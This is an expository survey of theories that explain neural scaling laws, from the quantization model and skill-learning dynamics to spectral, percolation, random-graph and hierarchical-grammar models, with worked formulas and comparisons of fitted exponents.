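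The definition of a quantum adds to the difficulty because it covers both a single fact and a procedure for adding long numbers, which surely don't need the same number of parameters. If the k-th quantum took a number of parameters proportional to √k, n would grow as N^(2/3), and with α = 0.4 the exponent for parameters would be 0.27. A measured exponent therefore doesn't determine α unless one knows how many parameters each quantum takes. There is also no agreed way to count quanta. In the clustering experiment, the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves.

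In the quantization model, the scaling exponents for parameters and data both depend on α. Eliminating α shows that the data exponent should equal the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents published by other researchers and found the data too messy to decide whether it holds.

In the quantization model, a skill should appear once the amount of training data reaches τ divided by the skill's frequency, so a skill ten times rarer than another needs ten times as much data. If we could estimate how often a future capability would help predict training text, we could forecast when it will appear. This requires a way to identify skills in text before a network has learned them, but the gradient method works only on predictions that a model already gets right.

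### Skills that compete or depend on each other

In the quantization model, the time it takes to learn a skill doesn't depend on the other skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), three of whom also co-wrote the quantization paper, found that learning one skill can delay learning another. They trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If the time to learn a skill were proportional to 1/p_k, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and the network made most of its progress on it after it had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

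A simplified network in which each of two skills corresponds to a fixed direction in parameter space explains the difference between optimizers. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients of the two skills, and each skill progresses at a speed proportional to its frequency. SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every parameter by the same amount. If one skill has a much larger gradient, it determines almost all of the signs, and the other skill makes little progress until the first is complete and its gradient vanishes. Adam's behaviour was between that of gradient descent and SignGD.

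Liu and colleagues condensed this into a Resource model, in which skills receive shares of a fixed learning capacity. Let u_k be the part of skill k that the network has yet to learn. Then u_k falls at a rate proportional to

p_k·u_k/(p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + N_0),

where N_0 stands for wasted capacity. With two skills and no waste, the equation has an exact solution. If the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer skill takes 1.6 times as long as the common one to reach 95%. At 0.99 and 0.01 it takes 2.0 times as long, and the ratio can't rise much further, because the rare skill receives the whole capacity as soon as the common one is finished. Under plain gradient descent the second ratio would be 99.

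In the limit of very unequal skills, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, networks learn the skills one after another. The number of learned skills is then proportional to the number of steps, so the exponent for steps would be α instead of α/(1+α). For the 500 subtasks this gives 0.4, which is closer to the measured 0.45 than the 0.29 given by α/(1+α). But in their simulations only steep frequency distributions and the first few skills showed a clean Domino effect, while the other skills had smoother, overlapping curves. The parity experiment therefore probably falls between the two predictions. The exponent for training steps depends on the optimizer as well as on the data.

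Skills can also depend on each other. When one task was a component of another, Liu and colleagues observed a Domino effect, in which the network couldn't make progress on the second task until it had learned the first. Michaud and colleagues had already acknowledged that quanta may form a hierarchy of dependencies. In that case frequency alone doesn't determine the order of learning, because a common skill may build on a rarer one that has to be learned first. The grammars in the earlier sections generate data of this kind, and *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) combines them with Hutter's argument by giving their rules Zipf-distributed frequencies.

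### Positions in board games

AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, provides evidence from a very different kind of data. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. In 2022 Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found that its playing strength grows as a power of the network's size. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they counted how often each position came up in the program's training games of Connect Four and Pentago. The frequencies followed a power law in rank, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0.

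The rules of the games are enough to produce a distribution of this kind. If every position allowed seven moves and players chose at random, there would be 7 positions after one move, each with probability 1/7, and 49 after two moves, each with probability 1/49. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the probability of each by seven, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. Random play under the actual rules gave a similar but smoother curve.

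If the exponent is at most 1, α is zero or less and Michaud's formula for the loss breaks down. Neumann and Gros nevertheless found that the two power laws are linked. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the trained program deviates from its preferred move. Lower temperatures made the rare end of the frequency distribution steeper, and the scaling exponent of playing strength changed with it, though not linearly. The quality of the program's choices stayed the same over this range, which they take as evidence that the frequencies cause the change in the scaling exponent. However, at the lowest temperatures, a few popular games accounted for 75 to 90% of all positions, so it is hard to tell how much the rare positions mattered.

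Larger networks had lower losses on individual positions, but every network's loss rose with frequency rank, so the program was worst at evaluating rare positions. Rare positions in Connect Four tend to occur late in the game, when few moves remain, and a conventional solver evaluates them much faster than common ones. The networks were therefore better at harder positions because they had seen them more often. This suggests that frequency, more than difficulty, is the main influence on the order of learning. But the loss rose smoothly with rank, whereas a strict version of the quantization model predicts a step from learned to unlearned. Neumann and Gros suggest that this is because positions are not independent quanta.

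In Oware and Checkers, playing strength improved with network size up to a point and then declined. Players remove pieces during these games, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which are very common in the data but matter little for winning. In Oware, larger networks evaluated these endings better than smaller networks did, but evaluated openings worse. The largest network first learned the openings and later partly forgot them. The quantization model does not allow for forgetting, because it assumes that a larger network keeps everything a smaller one knows and adds more. Neumann and Gros think the forgetting may occur because the training targets for opening positions change as the program improves, while the outcome of an ending is already decided. Removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, which may mean that late positions only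 partly coincide with the skills the networks overfit.

### Scaling when data are limited

The original model treats parameters and data as separate limits, so a network learns as many quanta as the scarcer resource allows. In practice the two interact. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this interaction when computing power is ample but the amount of text is fixed, so the network trains on the same text many times.

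The usual formula, known as the Chinchilla law after a language model from DeepMind, adds a term for parameters to a term for data:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/P^b.

Here P counts the distinct tokens in the training set. Because the terms are separate, the benefit of going from 100 to 400 million tokens should be the same for every network size. Xu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens, tuning the training settings for each combination. The benefit of more data instead grew with network size.

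An interaction of this kind follows from the skills picture. Suppose that a network has room for 100 skills and the data contain enough examples for 1,000. One simple way to combine the limits is to add their reciprocals, which gives 1/(1/100 + 1/1,000), or about 91 skills. Data for 2,000 skills would raise this only to 95. With room for 10,000 skills, the same increase in data takes the network from 909 skills to 1,667. Michaud proposed a formula of this type, the Quanta law, in 2026. Xu and colleagues generalised it to

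loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/P^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

which they call SoftQ. The additional constant ρ sets how abruptly one limit takes over from the other. With ρ = 1 the formula is the Quanta law, and as ρ increases it approaches the original model, in which only the scarcer resource counts. When data are unlimited, the excess loss falls as N^(−α), and when the network is unlimited, it falls as P^(−α/(1+α)).

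Xu and colleagues fitted four formulas to their 20 results. They then fitted them again without the results for 400 million tokens and predicted those. Finally, they fitted them to an independent set of results from Konwoo Kim and colleagues. The fourth formula, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, extends the Chinchilla law to repeated data. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the loss:

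| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicting 400 million tokens | Results of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants, yet its error on the first two tests is roughly half that of the Chinchilla law. SoftQ's error is lower still, but the skills theory doesn't provide a value for ρ, so the further improvement comes from fitting it.

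The results favour a formula in which the two resources interact. They are much weaker evidence for discrete skills, because any theory in which a small network can't use extra data would predict some interaction, and Xu and colleagues did not examine what the networks had learned. Their networks and datasets were also small by current standards, and they used a single architecture and optimizer. The fitted SoftQ law gives a data exponent of 0.125 for an unlimited network, which corresponds to an α of about 0.14. The same fit puts the lowest possible loss at 0.306, about a tenth of the measured losses, so this value of α depends on a long extrapolation.

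## Other data models that produce power-law learning curves

In the quantization model, the excess loss follows a power law because the frequencies of the skills follow one. Other theorists have derived power-law learning curves from the geometry of the data or from a power law in the data's variance, and transformers have produced such curves on data that contain no power law. A power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

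### Data near a low-dimensional surface

One of the older explanations that Favero reviewed is that images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued that a network only has to approximate its target on this manifold, so the scaling exponent depends on the manifold's dimension D and not on the number of input features.

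The derivation is short. Networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, compute functions that are straight over small regions. Suppose that a network with N parameters covers the surface with about N such regions. Halving their width takes 2^D times as many, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/D). A flat piece laid against a smoothly curved function misses it by an amount proportional to the square of the width. The squared-error loss squares this amount again, which gives

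excess loss ∝ N^(−4/D).

Halving the excess loss takes twice as many parameters when D = 4, where the exponent is 1, 8 times as many when D = 12, and 1,024 times as many when D = 40. A cruder method that uses a constant value on each region has an exponent of 2/D. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to training data. P examples scattered over the surface lie about P^(−1/D) apart, so a limited dataset restricts resolution just as a limited network does. The exponent is again inversely proportional to D.

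In this explanation the power law comes from the geometry, so the data need not contain one. The explanation also makes a testable prediction, since D can in principle be measured from the dataset alone. A reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments found an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, which would require D to be about 11. Favero's review put the estimates for visual data in the tens or hundreds. For language it isn't clear what the surface would be, because text consists of discrete tokens.

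### Latent features with a power-law spectrum

The spectrum of a dataset lists the variance of the data along each of a set of uncorrelated directions, from largest to smallest. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) computed spectra for CIFAR-10 photographs and for Wikipedia text that the language model GPT-2 had converted into lists of numbers. From about the tenth direction on, the variance along the k-th direction fell roughly as k^(−(1+α)), with no gap separating informative directions from noise.

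They then wrote down a procedure with this property:

1. For each example, draw M independent latent variables from bell-shaped distributions. The variance of the k-th is proportional to k^(−(1+α)).
2. Calculate the label as a weighted sum of all M variables, with random weights that stay fixed for the whole dataset.
3. Give the learner N random mixtures of the latent variables instead of the variables themselves. It fits the labels by least squares, with a penalty on large weights.

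A learner that has captured the first n directions still misses the variance of all the others, and the sum of k^(−(1+α)) beyond n is proportional to n^(−α). The quantization model contains the same sum, with frequencies in place of variances. The remaining question is how n depends on N and P. In simulations, the loss closely followed

loss = L₀·(1/N + 1/P)^α,

so the scarcer resource sets n. Take α = 1 and N = 1,000. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cuts the loss by a factor of 1.8, but no further amount of data can cut it by more than another factor of 1.1. The curve has reached a plateau that only a larger network can lower.

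The Quanta law, without its constant floor, is (A/N + B/P^(1/(1+α)))^α. The two formulas differ only in the power of P, so Xu and colleagues' finding that the benefit of more data increases with network size also confirms a prediction of the spectral model. The powers differ because the two models generate data differently. In the spectral model, every example contains all the latent variables, so each new example lets the learner pin down roughly one more direction. In the skills model, each example concerns a single skill, so the learner needs many examples to encounter the rare ones.

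The power law holds only while the number M of latent variables is much larger than both N and P. Once either exceeds M, performance levels off. Maloney and colleagues pointed out that no experiment on language models had yet shown this plateau, and the value of M for text or images is unknown.

The spectrum of CIFAR-10 can have at most 3,072 values, even with 50,000 training images, because each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Maloney and colleagues passed 15,000 of the images through a layer of random ReLU units, and the power-law part of the spectrum grew longer as they added units. A layer without the ReLU step did not lengthen it. They conjecture that better architectures are better at preserving the power law of the data. They also showed that linear regression on random features produces no scaling law when all directions have equal variance, and concluded that scaling laws depend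 on a particular structure in the data. They reached this conclusion in a much simpler setting than a trained transformer.

### Clusters that form by chance

In percolation on a large grid, each square is black with probability p, and a cluster is a connected group of black squares. At low p all clusters are small, but above a threshold value of p one cluster extends across the whole grid, however large the grid is.

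A tree in which every site has three neighbours shows where the threshold comes from. As we move outwards from a black site, each new site has two unvisited neighbours, of which 2p are black on average. If 2p is below 1, the cluster dies out. The average size of the cluster around a black site is 1 + 3p/(1 − 2p), which is 7 at p = 0.4, 14.5 at p = 0.45 and 74.5 at p = 0.49, and becomes infinite at p = 0.5. With z neighbours the threshold is 1/(z − 1). A point on a 100-dimensional grid has 200 neighbours, so the threshold there is about 0.5%. The tree approximates a grid well in six or more dimensions because paths that separate hardly ever meet again.

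In *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024), Ari Brill applied this theory to datasets. The grid is the space of all possible inputs, and two neighbouring inputs belong to the same cluster if the same rule gives the correct output for both. Writing Python and composing sonnets need different rules, so they fall into different clusters. Brill argues that pixels and tokens are essentially arbitrary ways of encoding the world, and he therefore treats the connections between inputs as random. This gives three regimes:

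- Well below the threshold, there are only tiny clusters, and the learner has to memorise almost everything.
- Near the threshold, there are clusters of all sizes. In six or more dimensions the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), and each cluster is a fractal of dimension 4.
- Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and the learner approximates a single function on a single surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's argument.

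The middle regime contains separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, which is what Michaud and colleagues had to assume. To get an exponent, Brill calculates that a fraction s^(−1/2) of all inputs lies in clusters of size s or larger. He assumes a cluster's rank k is proportional to this fraction, so its size is proportional to k^(−2) and α is 1.

This last step is doubtful. A cluster's rank k is the number of clusters at least as large as it. That number falls with size s as s^(−3/2), so size is proportional to k^(−2/3), a decline too slow for the quantization formula for the loss to apply. The problem is visible in Brill's own figure that 90% of inputs lie in clusters smaller than 100. His simulations do not settle the matter, because he grew each of the 316 clusters outwards from a starting site. This method favours large clusters in proportion to their size, so the test data had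 the k^(−2) ranking from the beginning.

### Skills that improve together

The second part of Brill's theory describes how a learner divides its capacity among clusters, and it doesn't depend on how α arises. The learner has to approximate a function on each cluster, so it can now learn a cluster partially. If it devotes n_k units of capacity to cluster k, the cluster's remaining loss is k^(−(1+α))·n_k^(−c/D), where D is 4 and c depends on the learner (4 for a ReLU network). An optimal learner gives each unit to the cluster where that unit reduces the loss most. For α = 1 and c = 4, this makes n_k inversely proportional to k.

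With 1,000 units, the optimal learner works on about 174 clusters. The largest gets 174 units, the tenth gets 17 and the last gets 1. With 2,000 units, it works on about 316 clusters, and the largest gets 316 units. Doubling the capacity therefore adds about 140 new skills and almost halves the loss on each old one. In the strict quantization model, doubling the learner's size doubles the number of skills but doesn't improve the old ones. Brill's version fits the gradual improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw on most tokens. An abrupt gain can still occur when a cluster gets its first unit.

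Brill tested the allocation and the resulting learning curves with a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answer of the closest training example. The median results over 50 random datasets matched the predicted curves. Brill gave the method the shape of every cluster in advance, though, so the test left out the difficulty a network has in finding the clusters.

For data near the threshold, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5 and a parameter exponent of 1. The Chinchilla reanalysis found 0.37 and 0.35. Brill treats his exponents as limits for an ideal learner, so he takes the lower data exponent to mean there is room for improvement. For parameters, he suggests that a network's capacity may grow in proportion to its width instead of its parameter count, which would lower the predicted exponent to 0.39. If both explanations are accepted, only an exponent above the limit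 would count against the theory.

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) extends the model to the features inside networks. It predicts that networks near the threshold should have many "context features", which identify the cluster an input belongs to, along with other features that locate the input within its cluster. Neurons that respond only to French text or to code written in Go fit the description of context features, but this comparison is qualitative.

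Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, trained neural networks on percolation data. They split every cluster repeatedly into two parts, attached a random number to each part, and made the target a sum of the numbers along the path down to an input. The networks predicted the target about as well as nearest-neighbour prediction did, and a linear readout recovered the hidden numbers better from the networks' activations than from the raw inputs. The readout worked about equally well at every layer, whereas in the random hierarchy model each successive layer of a trained network becomes insensitive to synonyms one level higher in the hierarchy. Brill and Carlson's hierarchy sorts whole examples into classes and subclasses, while a grammar builds one example out of parts, and networks may well represent the two kinds of tree differently.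 The experiments did not measure learning curves.

### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, asked whether power-law learning curves require a power law in the data. They took 8,192 nodes and connected each pair with the same small probability, which produced 53,292 connections, or about 13 per node. A walker moves repeatedly from a node to a random neighbour, and the nodes it visits are the tokens of a sequence. Node and transition frequencies do not follow a power law, and correlations between tokens fall exponentially with distance. Only the current node helps to predict the next one, so a table of neighbours is all the learner needs.

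Two-layer transformers trained for one pass over each dataset still showed power laws. The excess loss fell with an exponent of 1.03 in the number of parameters and 0.75 in the amount of data. The best exponential fit had a mean squared error 7 times larger than the power law's for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

The power law in data is less surprising than it looks, because counting also produces one. If a learner counts how often each node follows each other node, the relative error of each count falls as one over the square root of the count. The excess loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as 1/P. Any learner that estimates a fixed, finite set of probabilities by counting eventually has this exponent, whatever the probabilities are. Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime. Counting doesn't explain why transformers have an exponent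 of 0.75 instead of 1, or why there is also a power law in parameters.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language. They first generated sequences from the word-pair frequencies of educational web pages, then generated them with small transformers trained on those pages, and finally used the pages themselves. The last column of the table gives the data exponent that the quantization model predicts from the measured parameter exponent.

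| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Quantization prediction for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Word pairs from web pages | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

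The parameter exponent falls by half between word pairs and real text, while the data exponent changes much less. The measured data exponent is above the quantization prediction in every row. The spectral model requires the first two exponents to be equal, which is roughly true for the small graph and the text from a two-layer transformer but not for the large graph or the word pairs. For the web pages, the two exponents varied by about 0.1 from fit to fit, so we can't use that row to choose between the theories.

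The random graph is also a problem for the quantization model, because all its transitions are about equally common. If each transition were a skill that a network either has or lacks, the loss should fall exponentially, as Hutter calculated for equally common items, but an exponential curve fitted much worse than a power law. This removes an argument for the model, since the power law in the loss would probably appear even without unequal frequencies. It doesn't refute the model for natural text, where frequencies are unequal. Graphs in which a few nodes have very many connections, and which therefore do contain a power law, gave similar results, with a slightly worse fit for parameters.

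Barkeshli and colleagues have no replacement theory, but they suggest that good solutions become easier for gradient descent to reach as the network grows, or that power laws develop in the activations even when the data have none. They also warn that small networks often fail because they are hard to train, not because they are too small to represent the solution, so training each size perfectly might remove the power law in parameters. In 2025 Yizhou Liu and co-authors traced the power law to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference between stored features falls as a power of the network's width, however often each feature occurs.

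### When many models fit one curve

A power law with an unknown floor has three adjustable constants, and loss curves are smooth, so a good fit is easy to get. The exponent is also less certain than it seems. Michaud and colleagues fitted the losses of the Pythia models without a floor and found an exponent of 0.083. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same data with a floor and found about 0.16. At 0.16, halving the excess loss takes about 76 times as many parameters, rather than 4,200 times. The exponents also changed with the range of sizes in the fit and with the training settings. Under more conventional settings, with a longer context, two-layer transformers trained on the same kind of web pages had a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.51. In both the skills model and the spectral model, the data exponent cannot exceed the parameter exponent.

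There is nonetheless a good general reason to expect power laws in natural data. Finer distinctions are rarer but more numerous. If every topic keeps splitting into subtopics, their frequencies follow a power law for the same reason that those of board positions do, and there is about as much to learn at each level of detail as at the one before. If nearly all the information were in the broad outlines, a small network would soon exhaust it, and if nearly all of it were in the finest details, the data would look like noise. Brill makes a similar point about percolation. Nothing in his model pushes data towards the threshold, but he thinks people choose datasets from which they can learn something useful. Data is therefore a plausible source of the power law in language, though the random walks show that it isn't the only possible one.

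A power-law loss curve also doesn't show that a network has acquired any particular ability. The learner of Maloney and colleagues never learns a feature, and its loss depends only on the variances of the data. One could generate data with the same variances and correlations as text but without grammar, facts or arithmetic. A network trained on these data could have a similar learning curve without learning any of the three. Such abilities must come from structure that is not reflected in the variances, such as the hidden trees of the earlier sections, and studying that structure requires evidence other than the average loss.

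Several measurements could distinguish the models. One is the relation between the parameter exponent and the data exponent, if both are measured on the same networks. Another is the loss curve for a single example, which has steps in a strict quantization model but usually falls gradually in the percolation model. The spectral model also predicts gradual improvement. If a loss curve stopped following its power law at some network or dataset size, while the other resource was plentiful, that would suggest a finite number of latent variables.

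With synthetic data, a researcher can also vary the skill frequencies, the variances or the dimension one at a time and see which changes the exponent. For natural data, predicting exponents in advance, which Simon and colleagues call the decisive test, would also distinguish the theories. For a dataset with a dimension of 20 and a spectrum with α = 0.5, the surface argument predicts a parameter exponent of 0.2 and the spectral model predicts 0.5, so a single series of training runs can show that at least one is wrong.

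## Which statistics of language set the learning curve

Natural text has words of very unequal frequency and probably also a hidden hierarchy. Each property alone can produce a power-law learning curve with its own exponent, so it isn't obvious which exponent a learner would have on data with both. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, by Cagnetta, Hyunmo Kang and Wyart, works this out for a grammar with both properties. The frequencies set the exponent for classifying a sequence, and the hierarchy sets it for predicting the next token.

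### Grammars with common and rare rules

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart changed the random hierarchy model at a single level of the tree, where they gave the k-th of a symbol's m strings a probability p_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)). At all other levels, a symbol's strings remain equally probable. The model has v classes and v symbols at each level.

Suppose the unequal probabilities are at the lowest level. As in the original model, the learner has to distinguish the correlation between a string and the label from sampling noise. A string occurs when its parent occurs and the grammar applies the right rule, so its correlation with the label is p_k times the parent's. The parent's correlation comes from an ordinary grammar with L − 1 levels and has a variance of 1/(v³·m^(L−1)), which makes the string's own variance p_k²/(v³·m^(L−1)). Rare strings also produce less noise, with a sampling variance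 of p_k/(v²·P). Signal and noise are equal at

P_k = v·m^(L−1)/p_k.

With equal probabilities, p_k is 1/m and the formula gives v·m^L, the original result for v classes.

A sequence contains s^(L−1) strings of the lowest level. If the network classifies it correctly only when it has learned the rules behind all of them, the error is 1 − q^(s^(L−1)), where q is the total probability of the learned rules. For large P this is approximately

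error ≈ s^(L−1)·(P/(v·m^(L−1)))^(−α/(1+α)).

Take L = 2, s = 2, v = m = 100 and α = 1. Ignoring constants, the thresholds and errors are:

| Rules learned per symbol | Examples needed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 16,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.6 million | 10% |
| 20 | 6.5 million | 4.7% |
| 100 (all) | 164 million | 0 |

If all rules were equally probable, the network would learn them all at about one million examples, and the error would drop in a single step. With Zipf-distributed rules, it needs 60 times fewer examples to learn the most common rules and 160 times more to learn the rarest. Going from 10 to 20 learned rules takes four times as much data and cuts the error by a factor of 2.2, close to the factor of 2 that an exponent of 1/2 implies. Adding a level to the tree would multiply the number of examples needed for every rule by 100 without changing the exponent, so the tree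 only determines where the power law begins.

This is Hutter's exponent for a learner that memorises single items. But memorising whole inputs can't explain the exponent here, because the probability of any particular input shrinks exponentially with its length. The network instead learns the rules one by one, from the common to the rare, and can then apply them in new combinations.

To check the formula, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained three-layer convolutional networks on grammars of depth 2, varying α in one series and m in another. The measured curves closely followed the predictions, and those for different m coincided when plotted against P/(v·m^(L−1)). Moving the Zipf-distributed rules to the top of the tree made little difference. These grammars permit every string, and changing one string usually changes the label, so the network needs all of them. If a grammar forbade many strings,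 a network could sometimes infer an unfamiliar string from its neighbours, and its error would be lower. The derivation also covers only grammars with unequal rule probabilities at one level. If the rules at every level were Zipf-distributed, a string's frequency would be a product of several such probabilities. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart expect their conclusion to hold there too but haven't derived it.

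### Why the tree sets the exponent in next-token prediction

A learner can't use latent symbols to predict a sequence's last token from its siblings, because no latent symbol summarises the siblings alone. It has to store the m·v permitted strings individually, as in Hutter's model. Learning the most common strings takes about v/p_1 examples, and learning the rarest takes about v·m^(1+α). One-layer transformers trained on a single-level grammar with v = 128 and m = 32 approached their final loss as P^(−α/(1+α)).

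From the next stage on, the learner can use latent symbols. Comparing signal and noise as before gives the threshold for the k-th most common string at latent level ℓ:

P = v·m^(2ℓ−1)/((1−f)·p_k·S).

Here f is again the fraction of strings that the grammar permits, and S is the sum of the squares of p_1 to p_m, which lies between 1/m for equal probabilities and 1 for a single rule. For s = 2, v = 32, m = 8 and α = 1, the thresholds are:

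| Latent level | Equal probabilities | Most common string | Rarest string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 1,100 | 72,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 million | 72,000 | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 89 million | 4.6 million | 295 million |

In every column, the next level needs m² = 64 times as many examples. The gain from each level doesn't depend on α either. Context helps by narrowing down the possible parents of the last token, and it does so in the upper part of the tree, where the rules are equally probable. Unequal probabilities lower the uncertainty in each ambiguous case, but equally at every level. The excess loss therefore still falls by a factor of f per level, with the same exponent log(1/f)/(2·log m), or 1/3 in this example. The frequencies change the shape of the steps, however. With α = 1, the network learns the rarest string of one level at about the same point as the most common string of the next,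 so the steps merge into a slope.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained transformers on grammars with these values and a depth of 4, using several distributions over the production rules, between equal probabilities and a single rule per symbol. The slope at large P was the same for all these distributions and matched the formula. They conclude that hierarchy is a prime candidate for explaining the scaling laws of language models.

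That conclusion relies on each symbol having a finite list of strings. If the list were infinite, the learner would never finish memorising the siblings, and this part of the loss would eventually dominate whenever α/(1+α) is smaller than the exponent from the tree. Ordinary word frequencies have an α close to 0, so natural text could well be in that regime, though the experiment on grammars can't settle whether it is.

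### Hidden features of unequal strength

In grammars, the argument from signal and noise is still an assumption about what gradient descent does. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, proved a similar result for a different kind of layered data, which the following procedure generates:

1. Draw an input of d independent numbers from a bell-shaped distribution.
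2. Calculate a set of hidden features. Each is a fixed random mixture of polynomials of degree q in the inputs.
3. Square the features, subtract their means and add them up, with weights whose size falls as i^(−κ) for the i-th feature. The label is a function of this sum.

The learner first averages, over all examples, the label times a table of products of the polynomials. There are about d^q polynomials, so the table has sampling noise of size √(d^q/P). A hidden feature stands out from the noise when its weight exceeds this value. The number of examples needed to recover feature i is thus proportional to d^q·i^(2κ), and after P examples the learner has recovered about (P/d^q)^(1/(2κ)) features. The remaining error is the sum of the squared weights of all the others, which gives

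error ∝ (P/d^q)^(−(1−1/(2κ))).

For κ = 1 the exponent is 1/2, and recovering ten times as many features takes a hundred times as much data. If we write 2κ as 1 + α, the exponent becomes α/(1+α), the same as for the skills in the quantization model. The exponents match because, in both models, the amount of data needed to learn an item is inversely proportional to how much the item reduces the loss.

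Depth matters here because the label is a polynomial of degree 2q in the inputs. Methods with a fixed measure of similarity need more than about d^(2q) examples, while the layered method needs about d^q. With d = 100 and q = 2, that is 100 million examples compared with 10,000.

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved that the learner recovers a feature above its threshold and fails to recover it well below. They need both results because the error formula assumes that the weaker features are still missing. The resulting rates match the best possible ones that *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) derives for a related model, with d replaced by d^q. For κ above 1/2, where the power law holds, the proof covers only labels equal to the sum itself. In simulations, features appeared in the predicted order, although the steps were already blurred with a few hundred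 inputs. The learner is an algorithm designed for this hierarchy, not an ordinary network, and the inputs are pure noise, unlike text. The power law in the weights is again an assumption.

### Two decay rates in real text

None of these models can predict the learning curve for a particular corpus, because nobody knows the number of rules per symbol in English or the strengths of its hidden features. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) therefore derives the exponent without a grammar, from two quantities that can be measured in the text.

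The first is how quickly context reduces uncertainty. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, that is, the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve with only those n tokens as context. H_n falls as n grows, towards a limit H_∞. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches the limit as a power law,

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

A large γ means that a few tokens of context provide most of the available information. This is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Claude Shannon's experiments on the predictability of English and proposed that the average uncertainty per character of a text approaches its limit as a power law of the text's length. In 2016, Ryosuke Takahira and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.23 by running compression programs on very large collections of mostly news text.

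Unequal frequencies can produce such a decay. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from Zipf's law and derives Heaps' law, by which a text's vocabulary grows as a power of its length. It then derives Hilberg's hypothesis from Heaps' law, and a scaling law for learning from Hilberg's hypothesis. Its example, the Santa Fe process, has a list of yes-or-no facts, each settled in advance by a coin toss. Each token names one fact, with Zipf-distributed frequency, and states whether it is true. A reader can predict the answer only if the fact has come up before, so the remaining uncertainty after n tokens falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), by Hutter's calculation.

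In this process, reading a context of n tokens is the same as training on n tokens. A language model, however, has to learn from P training tokens how to use the n tokens in its context. To connect P and n, Cagnetta and colleagues use a second quantity, the strength of the correlations between tokens at distance n. They put the correlations of all pairs of tokens at that distance in a matrix, whose largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. They assume that this value also falls as a power law, n^(−β). Other papers use β for the scaling exponent of a learning curve, which is a different quantity.

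### The prediction horizon

A corpus of P tokens determines each entry of the correlation table only up to sampling noise proportional to 1/√P. The strongest correlation at distance n stands out from the noise when n^(−β) exceeds 1/√P, ignoring constants. This requires P to be at least n^(2β), so the longest distance at which the data reveal any correlation is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

This distance is the prediction horizon. If the model makes full use of the tokens within its horizon and none of those beyond it, its loss is the conditional entropy at the horizon. Its excess loss is then (n*)^(−γ), which gives

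excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

We can check the formula on the random hierarchy model with s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4. Each time the distance doubles, the excess loss and the typical correlation both fall by a factor of 4, so γ and β are both 2. The formula gives an exponent of 1/2, the same as we found earlier from the thresholds of the tree. The derivation doesn't require a tree, so any text with the same two decay rates should have the same learning curve.

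The derivation assumes that a model soon learns to use a correlation well once it can detect it. Suppose that, after P exceeds the threshold for distance n, the loss from using the correlation at that distance badly falls as P^(−δ). If δ is larger than γ/(2β), most of the remaining loss comes from tokens near the horizon, and the exponent is γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, most of it comes from poor use of nearby tokens, and the exponent is δ.

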